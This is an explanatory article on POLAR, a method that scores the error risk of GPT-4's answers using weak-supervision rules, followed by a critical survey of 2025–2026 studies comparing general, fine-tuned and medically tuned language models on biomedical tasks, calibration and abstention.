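If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of texts, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so rule 1 is 90% accurate, rule 2 is 80% accurate and rule 3 is 70% accurate. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method requires the assumption that the rules do better than chance.

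Snorkel also has to account for which rules are independent. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five identical rules are 100% accurate and the five good ones 50%. Snorkel therefore tries to detect dependencies between rules. In the *Chemical-Disease Relation (CDR) Tutorial*, it found 215 dependencies among 33 rules, several of which were built from one another.

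When a language model is combined with the rules, its weight is hard to choose. The model is usually more accurate than any single rule, but if it has a large fixed weight, it dominates the result, and the combination misses the few cases where the model is wrong. If it has the same weight as each rule, a few crude keyword searches can outvote it. This second problem occurred in a spam-detection test that Zhao and colleagues used. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the test, but when they estimated its risk of error from a simple vote among GPT-4 and the rules, the ECE was 0.588.

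### One network fitted to every source

POLAR replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network, h, that takes the text as input and outputs a probability for each possible answer. Zhao and colleagues started from BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, and used a version trained on biomedical papers for the biomedical tasks.

Write λ₀(x) for the general model's answer to the text x and λ₁(x), …, λₘ(x) for the answers of the m rules. The loss of h against source j is

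ℓⱼ = −ln h(x)[λⱼ(x)],

or 0 if that source abstains. The loss is small when h gives a high probability to the source's answer. Training adjusts h to minimise the average, over many unlabelled texts, of a single number G(ℓ₀, …, ℓₘ) that aggregates the losses. The risk score of the general model's answer Λ(x) is then

POLAR = 1 − h(x)[Λ(x)].

The trained network needs only the text, so it can be used on the many texts that the rules don't cover. Ratner and colleagues cite the title "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", on which none of their 33 rules gave an answer. A network trained on the rules' combined output still identified magnesium as the cause, presumably because similar wording appeared elsewhere in its training data.

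Zhao and colleagues tried four aggregators. They also tried two simpler choices for h, a multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network) and logistic regression, both applied to BERT features. The table shows the ECE of each combination, averaged over four tasks and three general models. In the main experiments, all the weights w were equal.

| Aggregator | G | BERT | Perceptron | Logistic regression |
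|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Σ wⱼℓⱼ | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Quadratic | (Σ wⱼℓⱼ)² | 0.046 | 0.097 | 0.107 |
| Euclidean norm | √Σ (wⱼℓⱼ)² | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Chebyshev | largest wⱼℓⱼ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.095 |

The linear aggregator weights every unit of loss equally. The quadratic aggregator gives more weight to texts with high total loss, which are often texts where the sources conflict. The Euclidean norm gives more weight to whichever source h currently fits worst on a given text, and the Chebyshev aggregator counts only the loss for that source.

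POLAR can improve on a majority vote only because h is a single network that has to treat similar texts similarly. In effect, the method checks each answer against the sources' answers for many similar texts. If h could fit each text separately, POLAR with equal weights would reduce to majority voting. For example, if two sources answer no and one answers yes, the total loss is −2 ln(1 − p) − ln p, where p is the probability of yes. This loss is smallest at p = 1/3, which is the share of sources that answered yes. Squaring the total doesn't move the minimum, so the result is the same for the linear and quadratic versions.

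### One drug–disease pair from start to finish

Suppose GPT-4 is given the invented sentence "Tremor developed in 4 of 20 patients treated with lithium" and answers no when asked whether lithium induces tremor. Suppose also that the CTD lists lithium as a "marker" for tremor, which in Snorkel's description means the chemical is typically present with the condition.

Two of the 33 rules then return an answer. The database rule returns yes. The other rule returns no because it finds "treat" between the disease and the drug, and phrases like "mania treated with lithium" usually describe a therapy. That answer is wrong here, since the patients were receiving treatment for something else. GPT-4 also answered no, so the vote is two to one for no, and majority voting would put the risk of GPT-4's answer at only 0.33.

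Suppose that h was trained on many sentences in which a disease "developed in" patients after they took a drug, and that GPT-4 and the rules mostly gave the answer "yes" for those sentences. Then h might give "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. If GPT-4 answers "no", the POLAR score of that answer is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5, so this answer triggers a second prompt. The simpler version of that prompt, which they call self-verification, only asks GPT-4 whether it is sure and invites a new answer if it is not. The other version first suggests that the answer could be something else, then gives a sentence of evidence from each rule that fired. Here, it would include the useful evidence that the CTD lists the pair and the misleading evidence that the wording suggests lithium treats tremor. If GPT-4 had initially answered yes, the score would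 have been 0.2 and the system would have kept the answer.

### What the theorem guarantees

The method is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A network is Pareto optimal if no other available network fits every source at least as well and at least one source better. Suppose three networks have average losses against the general model and the database of (0.3, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is not Pareto optimal because the second fits both sources better. The first two are both Pareto optimal, and the definition doesn't rank one above the other.

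The theorem of Zhao and colleagues requires an aggregator that is convex and that decreases whenever any single loss decreases. The linear, quadratic and Euclidean aggregators qualify. Chebyshev doesn't, because lowering a loss that is not the largest changes nothing. The proof has two steps. Let uⱼ be the average loss against source j. If a network minimised G(u₀, …, uₘ) and another one fitted some source better and no source worse, that other network would have a lower G, which is a contradiction. So the minimiser is Pareto optimal. But POLAR's training applies G to each text and averages afterwards, and for a convex G a result known as Jensen's inequality gives

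G(average losses) ≤ average of G(losses).

Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the quantity the proof concerns. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how close this gets to a Pareto optimum.

Training with the quadratic objective can select a network that is not Pareto optimal. In an example with two texts, two sources and two candidate networks, network A has a loss of 0.5 against both sources on both texts. Network B has no loss on the first text and a loss of 0.9 against both sources on the second. B's average loss against each source is 0.45, compared with 0.5 for A, so B fits both sources better and A is not Pareto optimal. With weights of one half, however, the quadratic objective is 0.25 for A and (0 + 0.81)/2 = 0.405 for B, so training would choose A.

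The experiments support the method better than they support the theorem as an explanation of why it works. The guarantee is exact for the linear aggregator, where the two sides of the inequality are equal, yet the quadratic aggregator gave the best calibration with BERT. Zhao and colleagues read the Chebyshev aggregator's weak results as support for their theorem. Chebyshev did come last each time on the correlation between score and error rate, but with the perceptron and with logistic regression its ECE was lower than that of the quadratic aggregator, which satisfies the theorem's conditions.

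A more basic limit is that the theorem doesn't involve the true answer y. A network that fits GPT-4's answers as closely as possible and ignores every rule is also Pareto optimal, because no other network can fit GPT-4 better. And if GPT-4 and all the rules make the same mistake on a whole class of texts, h will learn that mistake and assign it a low risk, because the training data would look the same if the mistaken answer were right.

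The options for unequal weights have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues propose two ways to set weights from the correlations between the sources' residuals, the parts of their answers that a first version of h fails to predict. Suppose two rules have residuals that correlate at 0.8, and a third rule is unrelated to both. One scheme follows the largest shared pattern and gives nearly all the weight to the correlated pair, assuming that the two are independent sources that agree because they are right. The other minimises variance and gives the pair 0.26 each and the third rule 0.47, assuming that the pair are near-duplicates. Unlabelled texts are not enough to tell which assumption is correct. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with equal weights and checking against labelled examples if there are any.

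### Risk estimates on four tasks

The experiments used datasets and ready-made rules from *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for weak supervision. The task in CDR is to decide whether a chemical induces a disease, and in ChemProt it is to decide which of ten relations holds between a chemical and a protein. SemEval covers nine general relations between nouns, such as cause and effect, and SMS involves separating spam from other text messages. The general models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003, all now several generations old.

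Zhao and colleagues removed the labels from the training texts and used the test labels only for evaluation, but they tuned settings such as the learning rate on a separate development set. Even without training labels, the method relied on human effort, because people had put considerable work into the rules and spent decades curating the CTD.

They compared POLAR with three other ways of combining the same sources: a later algorithm also called Snorkel, majority voting, and WeaSEL, which trains a neural network directly on the sources' answers. The table gives the ECE for GPT-4. The last column comes from an ablation (a test that removes one component of a method) in which they fitted h to GPT-4's answers alone.

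| Task | Rules | Test items | POLAR | Snorkel | WeaSEL | Vote | POLAR without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 33 | 4,673 | 0.043 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.145 | 0.164 |
| ChemProt | 26 | 1,607 | 0.035 | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.216 |
| SemEval | 164 | 692 | 0.079 | 0.068 | 0.612 | 0.115 | 0.063 |
| SMS | 73 | 500 | 0.014 | 0.244 | 0.409 | 0.588 | 0.013 |

Across three general models and four tasks, POLAR had the lowest ECE of the four combining methods in 11 of 12 cases. Snorkel did slightly better with GPT-4 on SemEval. POLAR's advantage doesn't depend on choosing the best settings. The main results use the best of the twelve combinations of aggregator and network, which had an average ECE of 0.046, but even the worst combination, at 0.107, did better than Snorkel's average of 0.164.

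Nearly all the GPT-4 answers on CDR with the highest POLAR scores were wrong, so POLAR's low ECE there didn't come from giving every answer the same risk. Zhao and colleagues sorted the answers by score, split them into groups of 100 and measured how closely the error rate followed the average score. For GPT-4 on CDR the R² was 0.890, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. On SMS it was 0.980, but the 500 test messages make only five groups, and GPT-4 made very few errors on them.

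R² and ECE sometimes disagree. For GPT-4 on ChemProt, WeaSEL had an R² of 0.885 and an ECE of 0.278. Its scores tracked the error rate but were on the wrong scale, and Platt scaling with a few hundred labelled questions might have corrected much of that. POLAR's lead is therefore largest for users who have no labels. Users with a calibration set would want a comparison of the methods after refitting.

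The comparison also leaves out most scores that come from the general model itself, such as stated confidence and P(True). The only one tested was agreement among repeated samples, for GPT-3.5-turbo on CDR. That score had an ECE of 0.447, compared with 0.046 for POLAR.

### Where the outside sources helped

The ablation gives the most direct evidence on whether outside information improves calibration. On the two biomedical tasks, removing the rules raised GPT-4's ECE from 0.043 to 0.164 and from 0.035 to 0.216. On the two general tasks, removing them made almost no difference, and the version without rules was slightly better.

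On SemEval, GPT-4 made many errors and h predicted them quite well from GPT-4's answers alone, so the results there can't be explained by GPT-4 already knowing the answers, though that explanation works for SMS. Because h is a small network, it cannot reproduce every inconsistency in GPT-4's behaviour. It learns the usual answer for a type of sentence, and GPT-4's departures from that answer are often mistakes. Checking for such departures seems to have missed many errors on CDR and ChemProt, perhaps because GPT-4 was wrong about whole types of sentence and h learned the same misreading.

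Results for the other two models in the first version of the study fit this pattern only partly. The rules lowered the ECE for both models on both biomedical tasks, but they also lowered it on SMS, from 0.131 to 0.041 for GPT-3.5-turbo, so a weaker model can benefit from outside rules even on an easy task. Averaged over all twelve cases, the ECE was 0.122 without the rules and 0.046 with them. The version without rules still beat Snorkel, which used them, so part of POLAR's success comes from the network rather than the outside information.

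### Asking again when the risk is high

Zhao and colleagues tested the second prompt on CDR only. They first sent it after every answer. GPT-4's error rate fell for answers with a POLAR score above about 0.5. It rose slightly for answers with lower scores, because a second prompt can also lead GPT-4 to abandon a right answer. When they then sent the prompt only for scores above 0.5, both versions improved GPT-4's results, and the version with evidence from the rules improved them more.

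With only two possible answers, a score above 0.5 means that h rates the other answer as more likely to be correct. If the scores are calibrated, GPT-4 is wrong more often than right in this range, and the system could improve its accuracy by switching to the other answer without prompting GPT-4 again. Of 100 answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 would be wrong, and switching all of them would leave about 20 wrong. The published comparison doesn't include this control, which would show how much the second prompt adds to the information h already provides. Another weakness is that the same dataset both suggested the 0.5 threshold and supplied the final result.

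### The comparison with trained models

The researchers measured accuracy on CDR by F1, which balances two kinds of error. If TP is the number of true relations that a system finds, FP the number of false ones it reports and FN the number it misses, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Plain GPT-4 had an F1 of 74%. With the second prompt and the evidence from the rules, it scored higher than the best supervised result that Zhao and colleagues cite. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) got that result in *SAIS* with a system they trained on labelled documents. With the same help, GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher than 69.6%, the best result in WRENCH without labelled training data.

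SAIS was already two years old when the first version of the study appeared, and it performs a different task. It takes a whole abstract with the drugs and diseases already marked and decides which pairs the abstract connects. The CDR version in WRENCH is based on Snorkel's, which contains only pairs that occur in the same sentence, according to Snorkel's tutorial. Each mention of a pair is a separate question, but its label comes from the whole document. A sentence that mentions a drug and a disease without connecting them therefore counts as a "yes" if the abstract connects them elsewhere. If Zhao and colleagues used the published SAIS score, as their citation suggests, the two F1 scores come from different sets of questions, and a small difference between them means little.

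WRENCH allows a cleaner comparison because Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on the real labels of the same four datasets. The table shows the better of the two models next to GPT-4 without POLAR or a second prompt.

| Task | Plain GPT-4 (F1) | Trained on labels | Best without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDR | 74% | 65.9% (F1) | 69.6% (F1) |
| ChemProt | 42% | 89.8% (accuracy) | 61.6% (accuracy) |
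| SemEval | 67% | 95.4% (accuracy) | 88.8% (accuracy) |
| SMS | 99% | 97.0% (F1) | 98.0% (F1) |

On CDR and SMS, GPT-4 beat the small trained models without a risk score. It trailed them by 48 points on ChemProt and 28 on SemEval. The measures differ for those two tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The headline claim therefore rests on one of the two tasks where GPT-4 was already strong.

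The ChemProt results also show that good calibration doesn't imply accuracy. GPT-4 did badly on ChemProt, although its POLAR scores had an ECE of 0.035, better than on CDR. A pharmacologist could rely on these scores as a warning that many of the answers were probably wrong, but would still be better off with the trained classifier.

### A database that shares its origins with the answer key

Another problem with the CDR result is the source of the test labels. *Chemical-induced disease relation extraction via convolutional neural network* notes that the organisers of the CDR benchmark generated it from the CTD, the same database that POLAR's rules consult. According to *AuDis*, 1,400 of the benchmark's 1,500 articles, including 400 of the 500 test articles, came from an earlier project of the CTD and the drug company Pfizer. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* describes how five CTD curators read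 the project's articles and recorded the relations under the database's usual procedure. The other 100 test articles were newly curated for the benchmark.

The Snorkel tutorial makes it possible to measure the overlap on its development set of 888 pairs, 296 of which have the label "yes". The rule that answers yes when the CTD lists the chemical as a marker for the disease fired on 532 pairs, and these included 294 of the 296. Of the 356 pairs without such a listing, 354 had the label "no". Looking the pair up in the database and ignoring the text completely would give an F1 of

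2 × 294 / (2 × 294 + 238 + 2) = 71%.

That is higher than the 67.5% that Snorkel reached by combining all 33 rules on the same pairs, and close to plain GPT-4's 74%, though GPT-4's figure comes from the test set.

A listing does not prove that a particular text states the relation, since 238 of the 532 listed pairs had the label "no". *A Distant Supervision Corpus for Extracting Biomedical Relationships* (Zhang, Mohan and colleagues, 2022) likewise puts the accuracy of labels made by matching CTD entries to abstracts at about 78%. But because of the overlap, whenever GPT-4 misses a true relation and receives the second prompt, that prompt will almost always include a database entry that points to the right answer. GPT-4 would not get this help with a side effect that nobody has yet entered in the database, and discovering new side effects is one of the main reasons to read this literature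 automatically.

Ratner and colleagues guarded against this in 2017 by removing a random half of the relations in the CTD and testing only on pairs that were absent from the remaining half. Under these conditions, Snorkel's best F1 on CDR was 45.3%, and a network trained on hand-made labels reached 47.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, because the models and the selection of pairs differ, but they suggest that the task is much harder when the answer isn't in the database. *Improving chemical disease relation extraction with rich features and weakly labeled data* took a similar precaution by making sure that none of the 18,410 abstracts it added to its training data from the CTD–Pfizer project overlapped with the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues describe no comparable step. Repeating their experiment with half of the CTD removed would show how much of the improvement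 remains.

The labels are also uncertain. When the convolutional-network study appeared, nobody had formally measured how often two curators agree on the CDR relations. The study suggests 77% as a rough substitute, a figure from a similar CTD task on chemicals and genes. With that much disagreement among experts, a lead of a few points over SAIS would be weak evidence even if both systems had answered the same questions.

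None of this affects the ChemProt calibration result in the same way, so that result is the better evidence for POLAR as a risk score. The claim about beating task-specific models rests on one dataset, CDR, because it is the only one for which Zhao and colleagues wrote evidence sentences.

### Other sources of outside information

POLAR requires a fixed list of answers and someone to write the rules. Zhao and colleagues concede that suitable sources do not exist for every application. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment with these or newer models.

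More recent work uses other language models, rather than rules, as the outside check. MIT News describes a method that compares a model's answers with those of several others and adds the result to a standard measure of the model's own uncertainty. The researchers wanted comparison models that were credible, gave diverse responses and were not too similar to the one under test. They tried more complex ways of choosing them, but taking models from different companies worked best. The method avoids the need to write rules and could extend to questions without a fixed list of answers. Like POLAR, however, it can miss errors that the model shares with its outside sources. This weakness is perhaps greater here, since models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and can pick up the same falsehoods.

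## General models compared with task-specific and domain-tuned models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared general and specialised models on many tasks besides CDR. None of these comparisons used POLAR, and most used no risk score at all. Models trained on labelled examples still outperform general models more often than not at extracting facts and classifying documents. On medical questions, tuning a model to medicine has improved results little so far, and the evidence on dedicated clinical tools conflicts.

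### Relations in research abstracts

*Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (Mraz, Curk and Zupan, 2026) compared four open general models with a specialist model on BioREDirect, a collection of research abstracts in which annotators marked genes, diseases, chemicals and gene variants and the relations between them. The test set has 400 abstracts and 6,036 relations. The general models were from the Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 families and had 26 to 35 billion parameters each. Their prompt described every type of relation, following the annotation guidelines, and gave a few worked examples. The specialist was PubMedBERT, a much smaller model that an earlier team had fine-tuned on the collection's labelled training abstracts.

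The ranking of the systems depends on how F1 is averaged across types. PubMedBERT had a higher micro-F1 than the best prompted model, Qwen 3.5 27B (0.56 against 0.44), but a lower macro-F1 than Gemma 4 (0.38 against 0.45). Micro-F1 pools the hits, false alarms and misses of all types before computing a single score, so common types dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores for each type, so a type with 13 cases counts as much as one with 2,759.

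| Relation type | Test cases | Gemma 4 31B, prompted (F1) | PubMedBERT, trained (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 2,759 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Positive correlation | 1,751 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Negative correlation | 1,192 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Cotreatment | 172 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Bind | 136 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Comparison | 13 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Conversion | 13 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Gemma trails on the three most common types, which make up 94% of the cases. When each F1 is weighted by its number of cases, as a rough substitute for micro-F1, Gemma is about 0.18 behind. Association accounts for about 0.16 of that gap.

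Gemma's lead in macro-F1 is just as lopsided, because it depends on Conversion, which has only 13 cases. Gemma's seven scores average 0.52, and the published 0.45 fits dividing their sum by eight, apparently because the scheme has an eighth type that never occurs in the test. Calculated that way, Conversion adds 0.09 to Gemma's macro-F1 and nothing to PubMedBERT's, which is more than the whole lead of 0.07. On the other six types, PubMedBERT has the higher average, 0.54 against 0.49. The result for Bind, with 136 cases, is better evidence that a prompted model can do better on less common relations.

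Annotators also use the Association label for relations without a clear mechanism, as a fallback when no other type seems safe. In one test abstract, the RNA molecule SNHG15 "was found to bind to miR-18a", but the answer key lists the pair under Association, not Bind. Gemma often chose a more specific type in such cases and was marked wrong. Mraz and colleagues think that some of these answers were defensible and that others read too much into the text. PubMedBERT had learned from the training abstracts how the annotators use the label, while Gemma had only a description and a few examples. So part of the trained model's advantage is knowledge of the annotators' habits, which is valuable for extending the same database but much less useful for finding out which molecules bind to each other.

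Results also depended on whether the prompt asked about one pair of entities at a time or for all relations at once. Asking pair by pair takes ten calls for an abstract with five entities, and it required up to 25 times as much computation. It found more of the true relations but also produced more false ones, often by linking two molecules that the text connects only through a third. A pharmacologist who must not miss a side effect might still prefer this method.

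### A strong general model against weak opponents

A genetics benchmark seems to reverse the result. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025) asked models whether a sentence links a given single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP, a one-letter difference in DNA) to a given trait, denies the link or leaves it open. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 with minimal examples in the prompt. Five BERT-type systems that the researchers fine-tuned scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

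That comparison used weak baselines, however. An earlier trained model, BioBERT-GRU, had already scored 0.881 on the same corpus. DeBERTa, one of the five systems, scored 0.56, but Creangă, Dinu and Gifu (2024) had brought it to 0.85 a year earlier in *Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*. The 2024 experiments also show that fine-tuning is fragile on a small corpus, since training only the last layer of the network worked well but training all the layers lowered F1 to 0.66. The corpus has just 483 sentences that mention both a SNP and a trait, too few for a lead of 0.01 to separate two systems.

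o1 did better when it had to judge a whole abstract. It scored 0.82, against 0.645 for BioBERT-GRU and 0.80 for an older Gemini model that the team had fine-tuned. Then came a harder question, whether the text presents a link as weak, moderate or strong. Here o1 managed only 0.38. A fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 0.60, and even a simple word-count model from the corpus's original paper had scored 0.45. Where "moderate" ends and "strong" begins is something the annotators decided, so labelled examples help here in the same way as with Association.

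### Strict lists of answers

Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a task with a much longer list of answers. The system classifies a document's sensitive content into one of 7 categories, such as medical or financial, and then into one of 51 subcategories. Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on 78,358 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. The comparison models received the same prompt but no fine-tuning for the task.

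| Model | 7 categories, synthetic documents | 51 subcategories, synthetic documents | Categories, public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, untuned | 86.3% | 19.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 23.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 11.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 21.0% | 82.0% |

The fine-tuned model led the commercial models by 15 to 20 points on the seven broad categories. On the 51 subcategories, it got more than twice as many right as any commercial model but was still wrong about half the time. GPT-5 often invented sensible names that were not on the list, such as "credentials.aws_access_key_id", and the grader counted them as errors. The subcategory scores therefore depend on both recognising the content and keeping to the list. A test that forced every model to pick one of the 51 names would separate these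 two abilities.

Fine-tuning also accounts for less of the headline lead than it seems to, because the untuned Qwen model already beat every commercial model on the synthetic documents by at least six points. Training added another 8.7 points. Dobrovolskyi wrote both the system and the synthetic test, and trained the model with the test's own prompt. On 500 documents from public sources, the lead over Claude shrank to 7.4 points.

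The results by source suggest that the training helped with the types of document it included. On phishing emails, which were one of those types, the fine-tuned model got 100% right, while the commercial models got between 28% and 55%. On medical transcriptions from a source that Dobrovolskyi had kept out of the training data, it got 82%, while all the other models in the table got 100%. It classified the remaining transcriptions as personal information and cited the US health privacy law in its explanations. A company that scans its files might still choose the fine-tuned model because it raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 2% of the harmless synthetic documents, compared with 22% to 63% for the commercial models.

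### Screening articles and checking trial reports

Reviewers who summarise the evidence on a class of drugs must first choose which articles to include. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (Proboszcz and Cichosz, 2026) compares methods for doing this on 15 such reviews. Because few articles qualify, it measures performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of selected articles that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant articles that are selected, and the curve shows how precision changes with recall as the threshold for selecting an article moves.

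The best prompted model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.495 with three similar labeled articles in each prompt. Without examples, the prompted models scored only a little above 0.4. A tuned random forest, a method from 2001, averaged 0.556 using word counts, and a fine-tuned SciDeBERTa averaged 0.531. A prompted model came first in only two of the 15 reviews. Size didn't help much, since Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.485 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged only 0.335, less than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

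The scores behind these curves came from the probabilities of the answer tokens, which worked better than asking the models for a number. The study is one of the few here that tested how well a general model's scores rank items, but it didn't test whether those scores were calibrated.

Another task is detecting spin, which means reporting trial results in a way that makes a treatment look better than it is. A common form is planning one outcome and reporting another. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could tell if a reported outcome matches the planned one. For example, "glycaemic control" matches the blood-sugar measure HbA1c, but systolic pressure alone does not match "blood pressure". A vote among three models reached an F1 of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs.

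Fine-tuned BERT models had earlier scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the same collection, before its duplicates were removed. Ajdovec and colleagues found 247 duplicates among 3,043 pairs. If copies of a pair end up in both the training and the test data, a trained model can score well by memorizing them, so the real gap may be smaller than ten points. Ajdovec and colleagues also tried to spell out the answer scheme by adding a rule to the prompt that partly reported outcomes don't count as a match. The rule raised OLMo's F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, but Llama 3 applied it so strictly that its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

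### Medical tuning and the Spanish residency exam

None of these studies compared the calibration of the two kinds of model. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) did, using 1,552 four-option questions from the eight MIR exams held from 2018 to 2025. The MIR is Spain's national exam for doctors seeking specialist training posts. The study tested four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, because it focused on models that a hospital can run on its own hardware to keep patient data on site.

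Two of the four models make an unusually clean comparison because MedGemma-27B is Gemma-3-27B with additional medical training. Each model answered with the number of an option, and its confidence was the probability of that number, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four options add up to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, 2018–2024 exams | ECE, 2025 exam | AUROC | Accuracy of the least confident tenth |
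|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.8% | 0.234 | 0.222 | 0.80 | 38.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 73.5% | 0.214 | 0.163 | 0.80 | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.6% | 0.221 | 0.186 | 0.80 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 0.297 | 0.261 | 0.76 | 30.3% |

All four were badly overconfident. Gemma's average confidence was 0.99, although it got one question in four wrong. Medical training lowered ECE by 0.026 over all the exams, but MedGemma was also 2.3 points less accurate than Gemma on the same questions. Its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since its AUROC differed from Gemma's by only 0.002, well within the margin of error.

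ECE improved because medical training lowered the model's average confidence more than its accuracy. When a model is overconfident nearly everywhere, ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy. Confidence fell by 0.047 and accuracy by 0.023, so the gap narrowed by 0.024, almost exactly the measured change in ECE. Temperature scaling could have lowered Gemma's confidence just as well without reducing accuracy.

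The 2025 exam took place after all four models were released, so they can't have memorised its questions. Their accuracy was 1 to 5 points higher than on the older exams, which is evidence against memorisation as the source of their scores. MedGemma compared better with Gemma on this exam, with about the same accuracy and an ECE 0.059 lower. Its AUROC was lower than Gemma's, but 194 questions are too few to be sure of the difference. The loss of accuracy from medical training may therefore not extend to new questions, but there is no sign that the training improves discrimination.

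### Why abstaining never paid

The MIR gives 3 marks for a right answer, takes away 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected mark is

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 25%. In terms of the release rule, t is 0.25. With four options, a blind guess breaks even.

A model's raw confidence is of no use here, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 0.25. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues therefore estimated p for each exam from the model's answers on the other seven. They sorted those answers into ten groups by confidence and used each group's accuracy as the estimate for new answers with similar confidence. Even the lowest group was right between 29% and 47% of the time, so under the rule every model should answer every question on every exam, and the gain from abstaining was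 zero in all 32 cases.

They also checked a policy that no candidate could follow, which was to leave out the least confident tenth of the answers on each exam after the fact. This lowered the score in 28 of the 32 cases. For example, 38.7% of Gemma's least confident tenth were right, so these answers earned an average of 4 × 0.387 − 1 = 0.55 marks each, and leaving them out gave up those marks. If a wrong answer took away 3 marks instead of 1, the break-even accuracy would be 50%, and the same answers would lose an average of 0.68 marks each.

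So the exam doesn't distinguish a model with a useful risk score from one without. Kalai and colleagues proposed penalties for wrong answers to remove the incentive to guess, but the MIR's penalty is too small to do this. As Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues point out, acting on a wrong recommendation in a clinic can do far more harm than passing the question to someone else. The break-even point would be much higher there, and an AUROC of 0.80 would start to matter.

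### Right answers for wrong reasons

The models did very well by the exam's standards. Gemma's score on the 2023 exam would have ranked it about 1,628th, with 43 of the 45 specialties still open. MedGemma would have ranked about 3,029th, with cardiology still available. These ranks are rough, since Gemma's could plausibly be anywhere from 561 to 3,687.

A high rank is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option. They then used a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare those reasons with explanations that physicians had published for 108 of the questions. Gemma rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason in 13% of its correct answers, compared with 15% for MedGemma, 19% for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Qwen3-8B.

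One question describes a former smoker with chronic lung disease whose fingertips have recently become clubbed. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but it ruled out pulmonary fibrosis on the incorrect grounds that the disease doesn't usually cause clubbing. Pulmonary fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, so a student who relied on the explanation would learn something false even though the answer was right.

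Confidence did not help identify correct answers with unsound reasons. It was about the same as for correct answers with sound reasons, and for Qwen3-14B it was slightly higher. This is expected because the score concerns only the chosen option.

The percentages are uncertain because they come from 60 to 79 correct answers per model and no physician checked the judge, which made at least one clear mistake when a model rejected a negatively worded option. Asking for reasons also lowered accuracy on these questions, from 77% to 62% for Gemma and by 4 or 5 percentage points for the other models. A hospital that tests a model on answers alone and then deploys it with explanations may get a less accurate system than the one it tested.

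The two Gemma models also accept images, and 171 of the questions included one. Gemma answered 67.8% of these correctly with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from another question. MedGemma showed the same pattern, so its medical training hadn't enabled it to use the images either.

These results all come from fairly small models that answered in Spanish without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models would be more accurate, but whether medical tuning would improve their discrimination is an open question.

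### Other medically tuned models

Comparisons that measured only accuracy had similar results. *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of decision support for HIV care, found that medically tuned models didn't beat general ones, except for MedGemma, which often came second. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared tuned models with the general models they came from on questions about the critical reading of biomedical articles, and found a significant difference for only one pair.

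*LiveMedBench* (2026) tests 38 models on longer answers, graded against a rubric. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, far ahead of the best medical model. The study describes medical models as strong for their size because MedGemma-27B (5.9%) nearly matched the general Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%). But the general Qwen3-14B, about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%. On this test, the choice of base model mattered more than the medical training.

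### Clinical answer tools

Doctors also use dedicated products that answer clinical questions and cite sources. One of them, OpenEvidence, reaches 40% of physicians by its maker's estimate. Two studies in 2026 compared it with general models and got opposite results.

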